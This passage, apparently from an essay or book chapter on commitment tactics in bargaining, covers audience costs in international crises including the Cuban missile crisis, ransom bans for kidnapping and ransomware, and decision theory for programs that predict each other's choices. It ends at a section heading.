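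Between 10% and 13% of subjects seemed to be obstinate themselves. They demanded more than two-thirds even when the other side could leave, and such demands remained common in later games even though they were regularly rejected. According to the theory, flexible subjects should have imitated them when there were no computer players and no way to leave. But demands above two-thirds made up 11% of the total in that version and 10% when players could leave, so there was no clear sign of imitation.

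Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people need a shared idea of what an obstinate player would demand before they can usefully pretend to be one, and that the computer players supplied this idea. The computer players may instead have given people an excuse for being greedy, but a further version of the experiment counts against this. Telling players after each game whether their opponent had been a person or a computer changed the frequency of 70% demands by less than one percentage point. The experimenters did not measure players' beliefs directly, so their explanation remains an inference.

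Willingness to imitate committed bargainers also varies with what people know about each other. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues likewise introduced players who never backed down. Men imitated these players more often than women did when subjects didn't know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they knew it. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

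## Governments that take public positions in a crisis

The siblings in Abreu and Gul's model could hold out for years before either believed that the other would never give way. A government's leader can convince an opponent more quickly by stating a demand in public, so that people at home will punish him if he later settles for less. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, a term James Fearon introduced in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Like Alice's deposit, the penalty gives the leader a reason not to back down, but voters or party colleagues impose it.

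In Fearon's model, each government knows how willing it is to fight but has to guess how willing the other is. A leader who expects to back down has a reason not to threaten in public, so a public threat is evidence that the leader means it. Fearon argued that elected leaders lose more by retreating, which makes their threats easier to believe and might help explain why democracies seldom fight each other.

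In the model in Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu's *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009), each government knows exactly what war would be worth to the other, so neither learns anything from the other's public threats. Leaders still have a reason to make such threats, because doing so raises the minimum they can accept. When both sides use public commitments this way, war becomes an equilibrium outcome.

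### How two public demands rule out peace

In a simplified example, governments A and B dispute territory worth 100. War would destroy 20 of that and leave each with 40. Without public positions, any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is at least as good as war for both.

Now A's leader publicly demands 65 and B's leader demands 55. Each incurs a penalty of 20 if he accepts less than he demanded. The penalty doesn't apply if he goes to war, since a leader who fights has not given way.

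| Division (A–B) | Worth to A's leader | Worth to B's leader | Who prefers war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–35 | 65 | 15 | B |
| 60–40 | 40 | 20 | B |
| 50–50 | 30 | 30 | Both |
| 45–55 | 25 | 55 | A |
| 40–60 | 20 | 60 | A |

A's leader now needs at least 60, which is worth 40 to him after the penalty. B's leader needs 55, because 54 would leave him with only 34. Together they need 115, but there is only 100 to divide. War is worse than an equal split for both countries, but every division now leaves at least one leader worse off than war would.

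The least a leader will accept is his public demand or the value of war plus the penalty, whichever is smaller. If A's leader had demanded 90, he would still have settled for 60. When both leaders make very large demands, peace remains possible as long as the two penalties total no more than 20, the amount that war destroys. With penalties of 8 each, both leaders would accept 48, so they could still agree on an equal split. Public positions can cause a war only if audience costs are large compared with what war destroys.

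A leader gains by being the only one to take a public position. If A's leader demands 60 and B's has said nothing, B can only accept 40 or fight a war worth 40, and A gets 60 instead of half. But B's leader would lose nothing by also demanding 60, since war is worth as much to him as giving way. If each leader has to decide without seeing the other's choice, both demanding 60 and going to war is therefore an equilibrium.

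A demand of 58 leaves the other side slightly better off yielding than fighting, so the leaders are playing Chicken. Suppose they would split the territory equally if neither made a demand. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands 58 with probability 0.8, so there is a 64% chance that both do and go to war. Each leader's expected payoff is 43.6, compared with 50 if public demands were impossible.

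Tarar and Leventoğlu see this as a reason for governments to negotiate in secret. It may also explain why leaders call a disputed territory indivisible. The claim can be a tactic for winning a large concession, and a compromise may still be possible.

### Cuba, 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, which it was already doing in secret. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later recalled that his idea was to install them before Washington could find out and stop him. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), the project advanced during the spring and summer of 1962, and the Soviets deployed the missiles in September and early October.

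President Kennedy took his public position while this was going on, in two statements quoted in the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. On 4 September, the White House warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if evidence of Soviet nuclear missiles appeared. On 13 September, Kennedy said that if the build-up became offensive, the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies. An American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October.

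Kennedy's warnings had seemed safe to give because most of his advisers thought the Soviets would never make the move he had committed himself to opposing. At a White House meeting on the evening of 16 October, Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency's analysts had not expected the Soviets to take such a risk, according to a transcript from the JFK Library. The CIA's director, John McCone, had been the exception.

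By keeping the missiles secret, Khrushchev had also lost the advantage of moving first. Like the builders of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, he had taken a position that the other side did not know about. If he had announced the missiles in the summer, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to oppose them before making any promises himself.

However, ignorance doesn't explain everything Khrushchev did. He could read Kennedy's warnings in September, before the deployment was complete, and he went ahead with it. The CIA study reports that during this period he changed his mind about how the United States would probably respond.

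By 16 October, some of Kennedy's advisers thought that the missiles mattered mainly because of what he had said about them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said the government was "very hard-locked" into its public position, and asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance apart from that. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, answered "not at all", although the military chiefs had told him that they changed it substantially. Kennedy then said that he should have said "we don't care" the month before. But he had said that the United States would not allow the missiles, and he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

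Kennedy's remark shows that a public position constrained him, but he didn't mention voters. He seems to have been thinking at least partly of what Moscow would try next, and in the same conversation he worried about Soviet pressure on Berlin. Domestic politics also came up that day. Bernstein writes in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (2012) that McNamara first saw the missiles as a domestic political threat to the administration. In this case, it is hard to separate the penalty at home from the loss of reputation abroad.

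Kennedy raised the stakes again in a televised speech on 22 October 1962. He cited his September warnings, accused the Soviets of defying them, demanded that they remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of his diplomacy, notes that he knew any public demand would put Khrushchev's prestige at stake. Such a demand could push both governments into "rigid postures of simultaneous commitment". Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, had advised trying private diplomacy first, because Kennedy could still turn to other measures if it failed. Bernstein finds it hard to explain why Kennedy and his advisers rejected this advice so easily.

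### How the two sides got out

The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* summarise two offers from Khrushchev. In a private letter of 26 October, he vaguely proposed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American pledge not to invade. In a second letter, which he made public, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Accepting the second offer openly would have looked like giving way under pressure. On 27 October, Kennedy agreed through his brother Robert to remove the Jupiters if the Soviets kept the agreement secret. The next day, Khrushchev publicly promised to withdraw his missiles, and the United States appeared to promise not to invade. According to Bernstein, only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew about the Jupiter agreement, which stayed secret for about 25 years.

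The territorial example shows why a secret concession can work where an open one fails. Suppose the penalty for retreating is 15 for each leader instead of 20. Each then needs at least 55, so no open division works. But they can announce that A will get 65 and B 35, and A can secretly give back 22. A's leader keeps 43 and incurs no penalty, because his public sees that he got what he demanded. B's leader gets 57, or 42 after the penalty. Both do better than they would in a war because only one is penalized for retreating. In the Cuban crisis, that leader was Khrushchev, who seemed to have backed down for very little.

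With penalties of 20, the arrangement could do no better than match war, because peace saves only 20 in total. B's leader also has to trust A to deliver the hidden part after B has retreated in public.

Neither side's position was as binding as it looked. Both leaders could still back down, like drivers in Chicken who announce that they will go straight but keep their steering wheels. Kennedy had promised to do whatever was necessary, which left him free to choose a blockade over an air strike, and Khrushchev could ship the missiles home. When Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the crisis, the United States held off retaliating. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, cites this as an example of restraint.

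Even leaders who want to back down may not control everything that happens before they do. Bernstein lists several incidents that could have led to nuclear war, though neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen to take these risks. A Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to help it.

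### Whether governments tie their hands at all

Political scientists say a government ties its hands when it makes retreat impossible or very damaging to itself. A government sinks costs when it pays for something before anyone challenges it, such as an expensive military deployment. The expense may show that the government cares about the dispute, but the money is gone whether it later fights or retreats, so it can still do either. Fearon wrote in 1997 that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

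Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of a war they would regret. He examined five commitment devices that Schelling and others had described and found that governments since 1945 had either avoided them or used them in ways that left room to retreat.

| Device | Reiter's finding for the period since 1945 |
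|---|---|
| Creating a risk of accidental war | Crises almost never escalated to war by accident, and governments did not create the risk on purpose |
| Alliance treaties | Every treaty has flexible wording that lets members stay out of a war, and no state has clearly broken one |
| Small "tripwire" forces abroad, whose deaths would compel a response | Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe for this purpose |
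| Mad leaders, real or pretended | No suicidally mad leader came to power, and Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon failed when they feigned madness |
| Letting a computer start a war | No state did this, and the Soviet Perimeter system did not give computers that power |

The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide how to help another member that is attacked. Each must take "such action as it deems necessary", so a government that sent only supplies could claim to have complied.

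The lack of accidental wars could also mean that governments did create such risks, but their opponents gave way before anything went wrong. Reiter tests this with two data sets covering all attempts at coercion that involved nuclear-armed states. He finds no case in which the fear of accidental escalation made the other side concede except, in part, the Cuban missile crisis. He denies that Kennedy was deliberately running such a risk even then.

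In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) reached a compatible result after studying more than 200 explicit threats demanding that another state change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than threats from other states, and nuclear-armed states did not manipulate the risk of war as strategists of the 1960s had expected.

Reiter says that governments tie their hands only in narrow circumstances, and then only as tightly as they think they must. On rare occasions, for example, a government has made a verbal statement that firms up a loosely worded treaty. Kennedy's September warnings are another example, since they were public and serious but did not commit him to any particular action.

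### Whether leaders pay for retreating

Reiter's argument would matter less if leaders could back down in public with almost no political damage, because their public positions would then not commit them to anything. The best evidence that backing down does hurt them comes from survey experiments. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's handling of a foreign invasion. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. People disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, and the effect grew with the seriousness of the threat.

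Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out a problem with this comparison in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016). Some people dislike the president's inconsistency, but others dislike that he threatened force at all. A president who has made a threat has already lost the second group's support, so only the penalty for inconsistency gives him a reason to carry it out.

Evidence from actual crises is much weaker. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders tended to avoid clear commitments, and the public cared more about whether it liked the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word.

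This absence is difficult to interpret. Leaders who expected a heavy penalty would avoid retreating or avoid making the threat in the first place, so historians would mostly observe retreats that brought little punishment. Cuba is also hard to interpret, because the public didn't know at the time what Kennedy had conceded. In a short review of Reiter's book, Gleditsch still thinks it should be a red flag if nobody can find clear cases of leaders whom the public punished for breaking a commitment to escalate. Leaders' efforts to avoid the penalty can explain why such cases are rare, but if it were large enough to push governments into war, at least a few leaders should have misjudged it and been punished.

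### Why these clashes seldom end in war

If Reiter is right, two governments rarely collide over irrevocable positions because they avoid taking them. A simpler explanation is how destructive modern war is. In the territorial example, a penalty of 20 was decisive because war destroyed only 20. If war were instead worth −1,000 to each side, as a nuclear exchange might be, the same penalty would raise the least each leader could accept from −1,000 to −980. Every possible division would still be better than war for both, so even leaders who had made extravagant public demands would do better to abandon them than to fight.

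The two explanations support each other, because governments want to keep a way out when war would be very destructive. But they apply to different disputes. Where fighting would do little damage, even a moderate audience cost could rule out every peaceful settlement, so avoiding public demands matters most in those disputes. Between nuclear powers, a public position is more likely to push a leader into an intermediate step, such as a blockade, that he thinks he can control.

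The safety of such steps is disputed. Reiter notes that the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 ended far short of nuclear war, and that Iran, Israel and the United States limited their attacks on each other the same year. He concludes that the risk of uncontrolled escalation is much lower than many commentators fear. However, a peaceful record is weak evidence about small risks. If 30 separate crises each carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, all of them would end peacefully about 55% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with both Reiter's view that the danger is trivial and a risk too high for any sensible government to accept.

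Reiter's case is stronger on what leaders choose to do, because he can use government archives to show what they intended. The Cuban missile crisis supports him on this point, since both leaders kept some flexibility and used it. The crisis also shows that avoiding binding commitments doesn't prevent every clash. Kennedy took a position that he regretted within six weeks, and the blockade that followed put a submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo close to American warships.

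Reiter treats American intervention in Vietnam as an outlier. President Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance committed him to defending South Vietnam, although he understood that the treaty gave him ways to stay out. Johnson had been Kennedy's vice president, but he did not know about the secret deal to remove the missiles from Turkey. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy, celebrated for his firmness, had made a concession.

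## Bans on paying ransoms

In 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took hostages in Khartoum, Sudan. Their demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated the American senator Robert Kennedy. According to RAND, the American policy of refusing to pay ransoms or make other concessions to terrorists who hold Americans began with this incident.

A government's policy of not paying ransoms is a refusal commitment, or is at least presented as one. Some governments also try to stop families and organisations from paying. If such a ban can convince kidnappers that they won't get money, they may take fewer hostages, but those they still take may be worse off because nobody can buy their release.

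### Selten's kidnapping game

By backward induction, a kidnapper's threat looks as empty as Alice's. Killing the hostage after the family has refused to pay gains the kidnapper nothing and makes him a murderer. But in Reinhard Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), families do pay. Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, assumed that a kidnapper might kill the hostage in anger if the family offered less than he demanded. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) describes and extends Selten's game.

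1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom D.
2. The family offers an amount C, between zero and D.
3. With probability a(1 − C/D), the kidnapper kills the hostage in anger. The constant a is the probability that he does this if the family offers nothing.
4. Otherwise, he chooses whether to release the hostage for C or kill the hostage and get nothing.
5. The police catch him with probability q. If he released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

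In Selten's version, the kidnapper never chooses to kill at the fourth step, because releasing the hostage brings in money and killing brings only a harsher punishment. The family pays because of the risk at the third step.

Suppose the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $2.7 million, a is 50% and q is 10%. The kidnapper demands $1 million. If the family offers a dollar less, it saves 90 cents on average, since it would have had a 10% chance of recovering the dollar anyway. But the risk of death rises by one in two million. A death is $1.8 million worse than paying, so the extra risk also costs 90 cents. The family is therefore just willing to pay in full. In general, the largest demand it will meet in full is

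D* = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q),

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. Asking for more backfires. The family would offer only $500,000 in response to a demand for $2 million, and nothing in response to a demand for $3 million. So the kidnapper demands $1 million, which is worth $900,000 to him on average before he allows for punishment. With a 10% risk of capture, the kidnapping is worthwhile unless capture would be as bad for him as losing $9 million.

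If every family obeyed a ban on ransoms and the kidnapper knew this, he would have nothing to gain from taking a hostage and would not do it. But if he took one anyway, the hostage's risk of death would rise from zero to 50%.

A ban can deter a kidnapper even if some families break it. Suppose capture would cost him $2 million if he had released the hostage and $4 million if he had killed the hostage, and killing has no other cost for him. He makes an average profit of $700,000 when a family pays and an average loss of $300,000 when it offers nothing, so kidnapping is profitable if more than 30% of families pay despite the ban. The ban would stop him if three-quarters of families obeyed it, but not if only two-thirds did.

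Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage survives. If the police try harder to catch killers, the kidnapper still prefers to release the hostage. But a released hostage may help the police find him. Suppose he has a 30% chance of capture after a release and a 10% chance after a killing. With a ransom of $1 million, he gains $100,000 on average by releasing the hostage and loses $400,000 by killing. With no ransom, he loses $600,000 by releasing the hostage and still loses $400,000 by killing, so a ban could give even a calm kidnapper a reason to kill.

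Sentencing also affects whether kidnappers kill their hostages. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines kidnappings in Italy from 1960 to 2012. It finds that deaths became more common after the penalty for kidnapping rose, which reduced the extra punishment for murder. Death rates fell again after Italy introduced tougher penalties for killing a hostage. A change in deaths after a ban on ransoms may therefore be due to sentencing rather than the ban.

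### When a promise never to negotiate fails

A government, unlike a family, can announce a policy on kidnapping before anyone is taken. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in a survey, *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they take hostages, the government decides whether to concede.

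A promise not to negotiate is certain to prevent attacks only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop them from taking hostages.

Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. Some terrorists gain publicity or martyrdom even if the government refuses, so they may attack a government they fully expect to keep its word.

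Whether terrorists try to take hostages depends on how likely they think a concession is and how well the targets are protected. Suppose they gain 50 if the government concedes, lose 5 if it refuses and lose 10 if they fail to take anyone. If half of their attempts succeed in taking hostages, they will attack if they think the chance of a concession is above 27%. If weaker protection lets 80% succeed, a 14% chance is enough. Better protection therefore makes a promise to refuse more effective when terrorists don't fully believe it. But if publicity makes a refusal worth 5 to them and a failed attempt worth 1, they will attack even if they are certain the government will refuse.

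The second condition fails when terrorists take someone whom the government can't bear to lose. Suppose the government's loss from conceding is 40, including the damage to its reputation, and its loss from refusing is 10 for most hostages but 100 for a few. Before any kidnapping, the government would like to promise never to concede, but once terrorists hold one of those few, it prefers to break the promise. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Terrorists who can choose their victims will look for these people, so the promise may not deter them even if the government would keep it in nearly every case.

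Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that were willing to make deals for hostages despite having policies of refusing to negotiate. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three Americans, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. In 1974, Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had taken hostage at Maalot.

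A government could strengthen its promise by outlawing concessions or penalizing them heavily. In the example, an extra penalty of more than 60 would make refusal the better choice even for the most valuable hostages. Lapan and Sandler also considered how conceding damages the reputation of a government that expects to face more kidnappers. This gives the government another reason to refuse, but also a reason to pay secretly while pretending it never pays, like the flexible siblings who imitated committed ones.

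### What concessions do to later kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how concessions affect later kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the kidnapping rate to change at unknown dates. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. If a group would otherwise have suffered 20 kidnappings, the 2001–2013 estimates imply about 33 to 37.

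These figures support the main argument for refusing to pay. But they measure the effect of concessions, which isn't quite the same as the effect of a ban, because a government can announce a ban and still pay, or rarely pay without having one.

Besides having different payment policies, governments send different numbers of soldiers, journalists and aid workers to dangerous places, and terrorists value their citizens differently. Following the same countries over time accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for changes that affect both concessions and kidnappings. For example, a terrorist group that grows stronger may take more hostages and also win more concessions, even if concessions don't encourage kidnappings.

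The number of victims is a poor measure of whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers. The United States refused to make concessions, yet terrorists kidnapped 84 Americans from 2001 onwards, more than any other nationality. Sandler argued that the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing how many Americans were within reach of kidnappers and how often the same groups took equally exposed people of other nationalities. RAND's paper on the American policy found the evidence that it deters kidnappers meagre and unconvincing.

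Terrorists who kidnap Americans for publicity may kill hostages because they value the attention, not because they have made a counter-commitment. Their response looks the same from outside in both cases. However, a government could hope to outlast a group that was harmed by its own defiance, but not one that gains from every refusal.

*Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article in favour of paying, argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and that they usually make political demands first and ask for money later. The Islamic State group, for example, made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after their capture. It then reportedly demanded €100 million for one of them, the American journalist James Foley. The article takes this demand as a sign that the group had little interest in being paid, but such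 a large opening demand could also be a bargaining tactic.

If the article is right about such groups, refusing to pay will deter them less than Selten's model suggests, but offering to pay may also help the hostages less. This makes it hard to compare the survival of hostages from countries that pay and countries that don't. If more American than European hostages die, the reason might be American policy, or that the groups most eager to kill Americans seek them out. A fair comparison would look at hostages taken by the same group at about the same time, though even then the group might treat nationalities differently for political reasons.

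Refusing to pay a ransom can lose about as many lives as it saves. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites Brandt and Sandler's estimate that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. Suppose that refusing to pay raises a hostage's risk of death by 30 percentage points, and that each later abduction has a 10% chance of ending in death. Paying then saves 0.3 lives on average and leads to 0.2 or 0.3 later deaths. This leaves out the harm of captivity and any further abductions that follow if someone pays for the later hostages too, both of which favour refusal. But the people whom refusal protects are not yet known, and a government will find it hard to ignore a known hostage whose family is on television.

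### Italy freezes families' assets

Italy had one of the world's worst kidnapping problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Law no. 82 of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of victims and their close relatives, which individual magistrates could previously do at their discretion. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reports that the law also made it a crime to try to negotiate with kidnappers. It gives official figures that kidnappers took 631 people from 1969 to 1991 and only 38 from then until the late 1990s, which seem to show that the law was a great success.

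Much of the decline, however, came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, compiled records of 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy from 1968 to 2012. The ’Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south, probably carried out most of them. There were 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, or about ten a year. Most of that second period had passed before the law took effect. Because kidnappings were already falling, a comparison of the years before and after the law would make it look successful even if it had no effect.

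Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation for the end of the kidnappings. Drug trafficking had become a safer way for gangs to make money, which explains part of the decline. The police had improved their methods, and kidnappers could no longer get prison privileges unless they cooperated. At Luino, in the north, the security forces killed an entire gang before it could carry out a planned abduction. Barbieri and Mete put most weight on politics. Television had made the suffering of families much more visible, and a weak government feared losing votes if it appeared unable to protect them. Their account is plausible, but part of it concerns secret contacts between officials and gangs, which were unlikely to be documented.

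The kidnapping of Cesare Casella, which lasted from January 1988 to January 1990, shows what a freeze could look like. The kidnappers first demanded eight billion lire, then reduced this to one billion, roughly €1 million in 2021 money. The family paid in August 1988, but the kidnappers kept Casella and called the money a first instalment. A magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required him to. The kidnappers raised their demand to five billion lire, then lowered it to one billion again. On Christmas Eve 1989, Calia arranged an ambush in place of a second payment, and armed police captured one of the kidnappers. Casella freed himself five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

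During Casella's two years in captivity, his kidnappers kept changing their price, so they were still bargaining rather than ignoring his family's inability to pay. They also had a reason to wait, because a desperate family might borrow from friends or find an intermediary. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, some of them from secret state funds. While payment remained possible, kidnappers had a reason to carry on even without a counter-commitment.

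The average kidnapping lasted 49 days in the 1970s, 99 days in the 1980s and 74 days in the 1990s. We can't tell from these averages whether the law shortened captivity, because the increase began long before the law and other conditions were changing too. Detotto and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the law's effect from those other changes by studying 134 victims who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010.

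Their method estimates how likely a kidnapping is to end on a given day if it has lasted until then. In the first version of their analysis, the law made almost no difference. After they adjusted for the trend toward longer kidnappings, they estimated that a kidnapping was about three times as likely to end on a given day under the law. The result therefore depends on how long kidnappings would have become without the law, and it uses data on only about 17 victims from the period after the law.

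Detotto and colleagues also suggest that the law encouraged "express kidnappings", which lasted four days or less. A gang might force someone to withdraw cash from a machine and release him before the authorities could freeze any assets. After 1991, Sardinian kidnappings were either very short or lasted about 200 days on average. But the estimate meant to confirm the law's role is practically zero, and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is about 72 times as large. The law may have encouraged express kidnappings, but the figures don't establish that it did.

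The study left out 28 kidnappings in which the victim died, so it can't show whether the law made hostages less likely to survive. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnappings, but warn that it could lead to more deaths and longer captivity. In Barbieri and Mete's data, 79 of 654 hostages (12%) died, and the death rate didn't change markedly over time apart from a brief rise in 1989. This gives no sign that the law made kidnappings deadlier, but there were so few kidnappings after 1991 that even a substantial change in the risk would be hard to detect.

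The years before 1991 might offer a better test. Some magistrates froze families' assets and others didn't, so researchers could compare cases from the same region, period and gangs. The main difficulty is that magistrates may have ordered freezes in the cases that already looked worst. Even a good comparison would show only how a freeze affects people already in captivity. To find out whether freezes deter kidnappers, researchers would need to compare places where gangs expected a freeze with similar places where they didn't.

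### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies Selten's game to these attacks, with files in place of the hostage. The family's loss W becomes the value of the files to their owner. The criminal's best ransom is proportional to W, so a backup that removes 90% of the loss also reduces the ransom by 90%.

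Two differences make ransomware harder to deter than kidnapping. The first is that the criminal's threat is easier to believe. A kidnapper has to commit murder to carry out his threat, whereas a ransomware gang only has to leave the files locked. Returning them may even cost the gang more, because some gangs provide something like customer support to help victims pay and recover their files. Gangs mostly need to convince victims that paying will work. Cartwright and colleagues note that some, such as the group behind the CryptoWall ransomware, developed a good reputation for returning files.

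The other difference is that attacks can be very cheap. Estimates of the share of victims who paid the criminals behind CryptoLocker, an early and successful example of ransomware, range from 2% to 40%. With a ransom of $500, even a 2% payment rate would cover costs of up to $10 per victim. A gang with such low costs can keep attacking people who have firmly decided not to pay, since it loses almost nothing when they refuse.

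Each victim who pays also makes attacks on others more attractive. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models this as a game among several firms over several periods, and examines whether governments need to ban payment or could address the problem another way. Suppose a firm would lose $5 million by refusing and $1 million by paying. It will pay, even if its payment leads to attacks that cost other firms $10 million. A ban makes the firm take that harm into account, but the firm loses $4 million more each time it is attacked. If its losses per attack stayed the same, the ban would make the firm better off only by preventing more than 80% of the attacks on it. This is the same kind of calculation as the mayor's 10% threshold for committing to refuse.

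Several governments have banned public bodies from paying ransoms or proposed to do so. North Carolina passed a law in 2021 that forbids state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware gangs or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. In July 2025, the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other businesses would have to notify the authorities before paying.

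North Carolina's rule against communicating with attackers resembles Schelling's advice to destroy the channel through which a threat would arrive. Like that tactic, it fails against criminals who don't know about it. A gang that sends its software to thousands of addresses may not know which ones belong to a county in North Carolina, and once the files are locked, the county can't recover them by refusing to communicate.

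Better-informed criminals could instead attack private firms, which these bans still allow to pay. They could also steal data and threaten to publish it, which would make refusing more harmful and backups less useful. A public body might pay secretly through a consultant. Hospitals raise the same problem that Lapan and Sandler identified with valuable hostages. If a locked computer system endangers patients, ministers will want to make an exception, and criminals who expect this have a reason to target hospitals.

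The models explain why a ban could reduce attacks, but not by how much. Counting attacks before and after a ban would have the same problem as the Italian figures. In 2014, for example, an international police operation effectively ended CryptoLocker by shutting down the network that distributed it. If a ban had begun that year, people might have credited the ban. A stronger test would compare public bodies under a ban with similar bodies in neighbouring states, and check whether attacks on private firms in the same state increased. Since a ban also gives victims a reason to hide attacks and payments, researchers would need information that didn't depend on victims' reports.

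A gang can profit from choosing another victim, threatening worse harm or looking for secret payments without committing itself to any of them. To make a counter-commitment, a gang could announce that it will keep attacking public bodies in Florida and destroying their files until the state repeals its law, however much money it loses. If it succeeded, every other gang could collect ransoms from those bodies too, so the gang would bear the whole cost of breaking the ban and receive only part of the benefit. The crime boss didn't have this problem, because there was only one mayor and he kept everything she paid.

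## Agents that predict each other's commitments

If ransomware gangs could predict that a North Carolina county would refuse to pay, the state's ban on paying ransoms would deter them even if they had never heard of it. Prediction can therefore replace the announcement that a commitment normally needs. But it also changes who gains from committing first, and an agent that predicts well can do worse than one that can't predict at all.

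Wei Dai, a programmer who writes on decision theory, discussed this problem with Yudkowsky online in August 2009. Backward induction starts from the last decision, but if one agent can work out another's choice before the other makes it, clock time doesn't determine which decision is last. Dai suggested using a logical order instead, the order in which agents take each other's decisions as given.

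Suppose two programs drive the cars in Chicken. Program A has a copy of B's code and enough computing power to work out what B will do, but B can't predict A in the same way. Under Dai's proposal, B comes first in the logical order, even if A makes its choice an hour earlier. B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to treat B's choice as fixed. B therefore goes straight, A foresees this and swerves, and B gets 4 while A gets 1. B only needs to know that A can predict it and will respond in A's own interest, so it doesn't have to throw away its steering wheel.

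### When it helps to be predictable

Yudkowsky asked for examples where going second was an advantage. Another participant answered that a general gains by knowing the enemy's plans while hiding his own, and that a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to make the first offer. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example, because a program that can predict its opponent's move wins every round.

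Yudkowsky replied that the winner could still count as going first, because it chooses a rule, such as playing rock against scissors, and then applies it. But the rule works only if the player using it can predict the other's move, and an opponent with more computing power could prevent that by choosing its move with a calculation too long for the player to finish.

In Chicken, if A foresees that B will go straight, A's best response is to swerve, which is what B wants. But in rock-paper-scissors, A's best response to foreseeing that B will play scissors is to play rock, which makes B lose.

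Prediction can also help both sides. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If neither can see what the other plans, each does better by defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes earlier work on "translucent" players, whose change of plan may be visible to the other player. Suppose one player plans to defect, and the other, who would otherwise cooperate, has probability t of noticing and defecting too. Cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 6(1 − t) + t = 6 − 5t on average, so cooperating is better when t is above 20%.

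*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Kovařík and colleagues about agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make new threats possible and leave the agents worse off.

### Stupid winners

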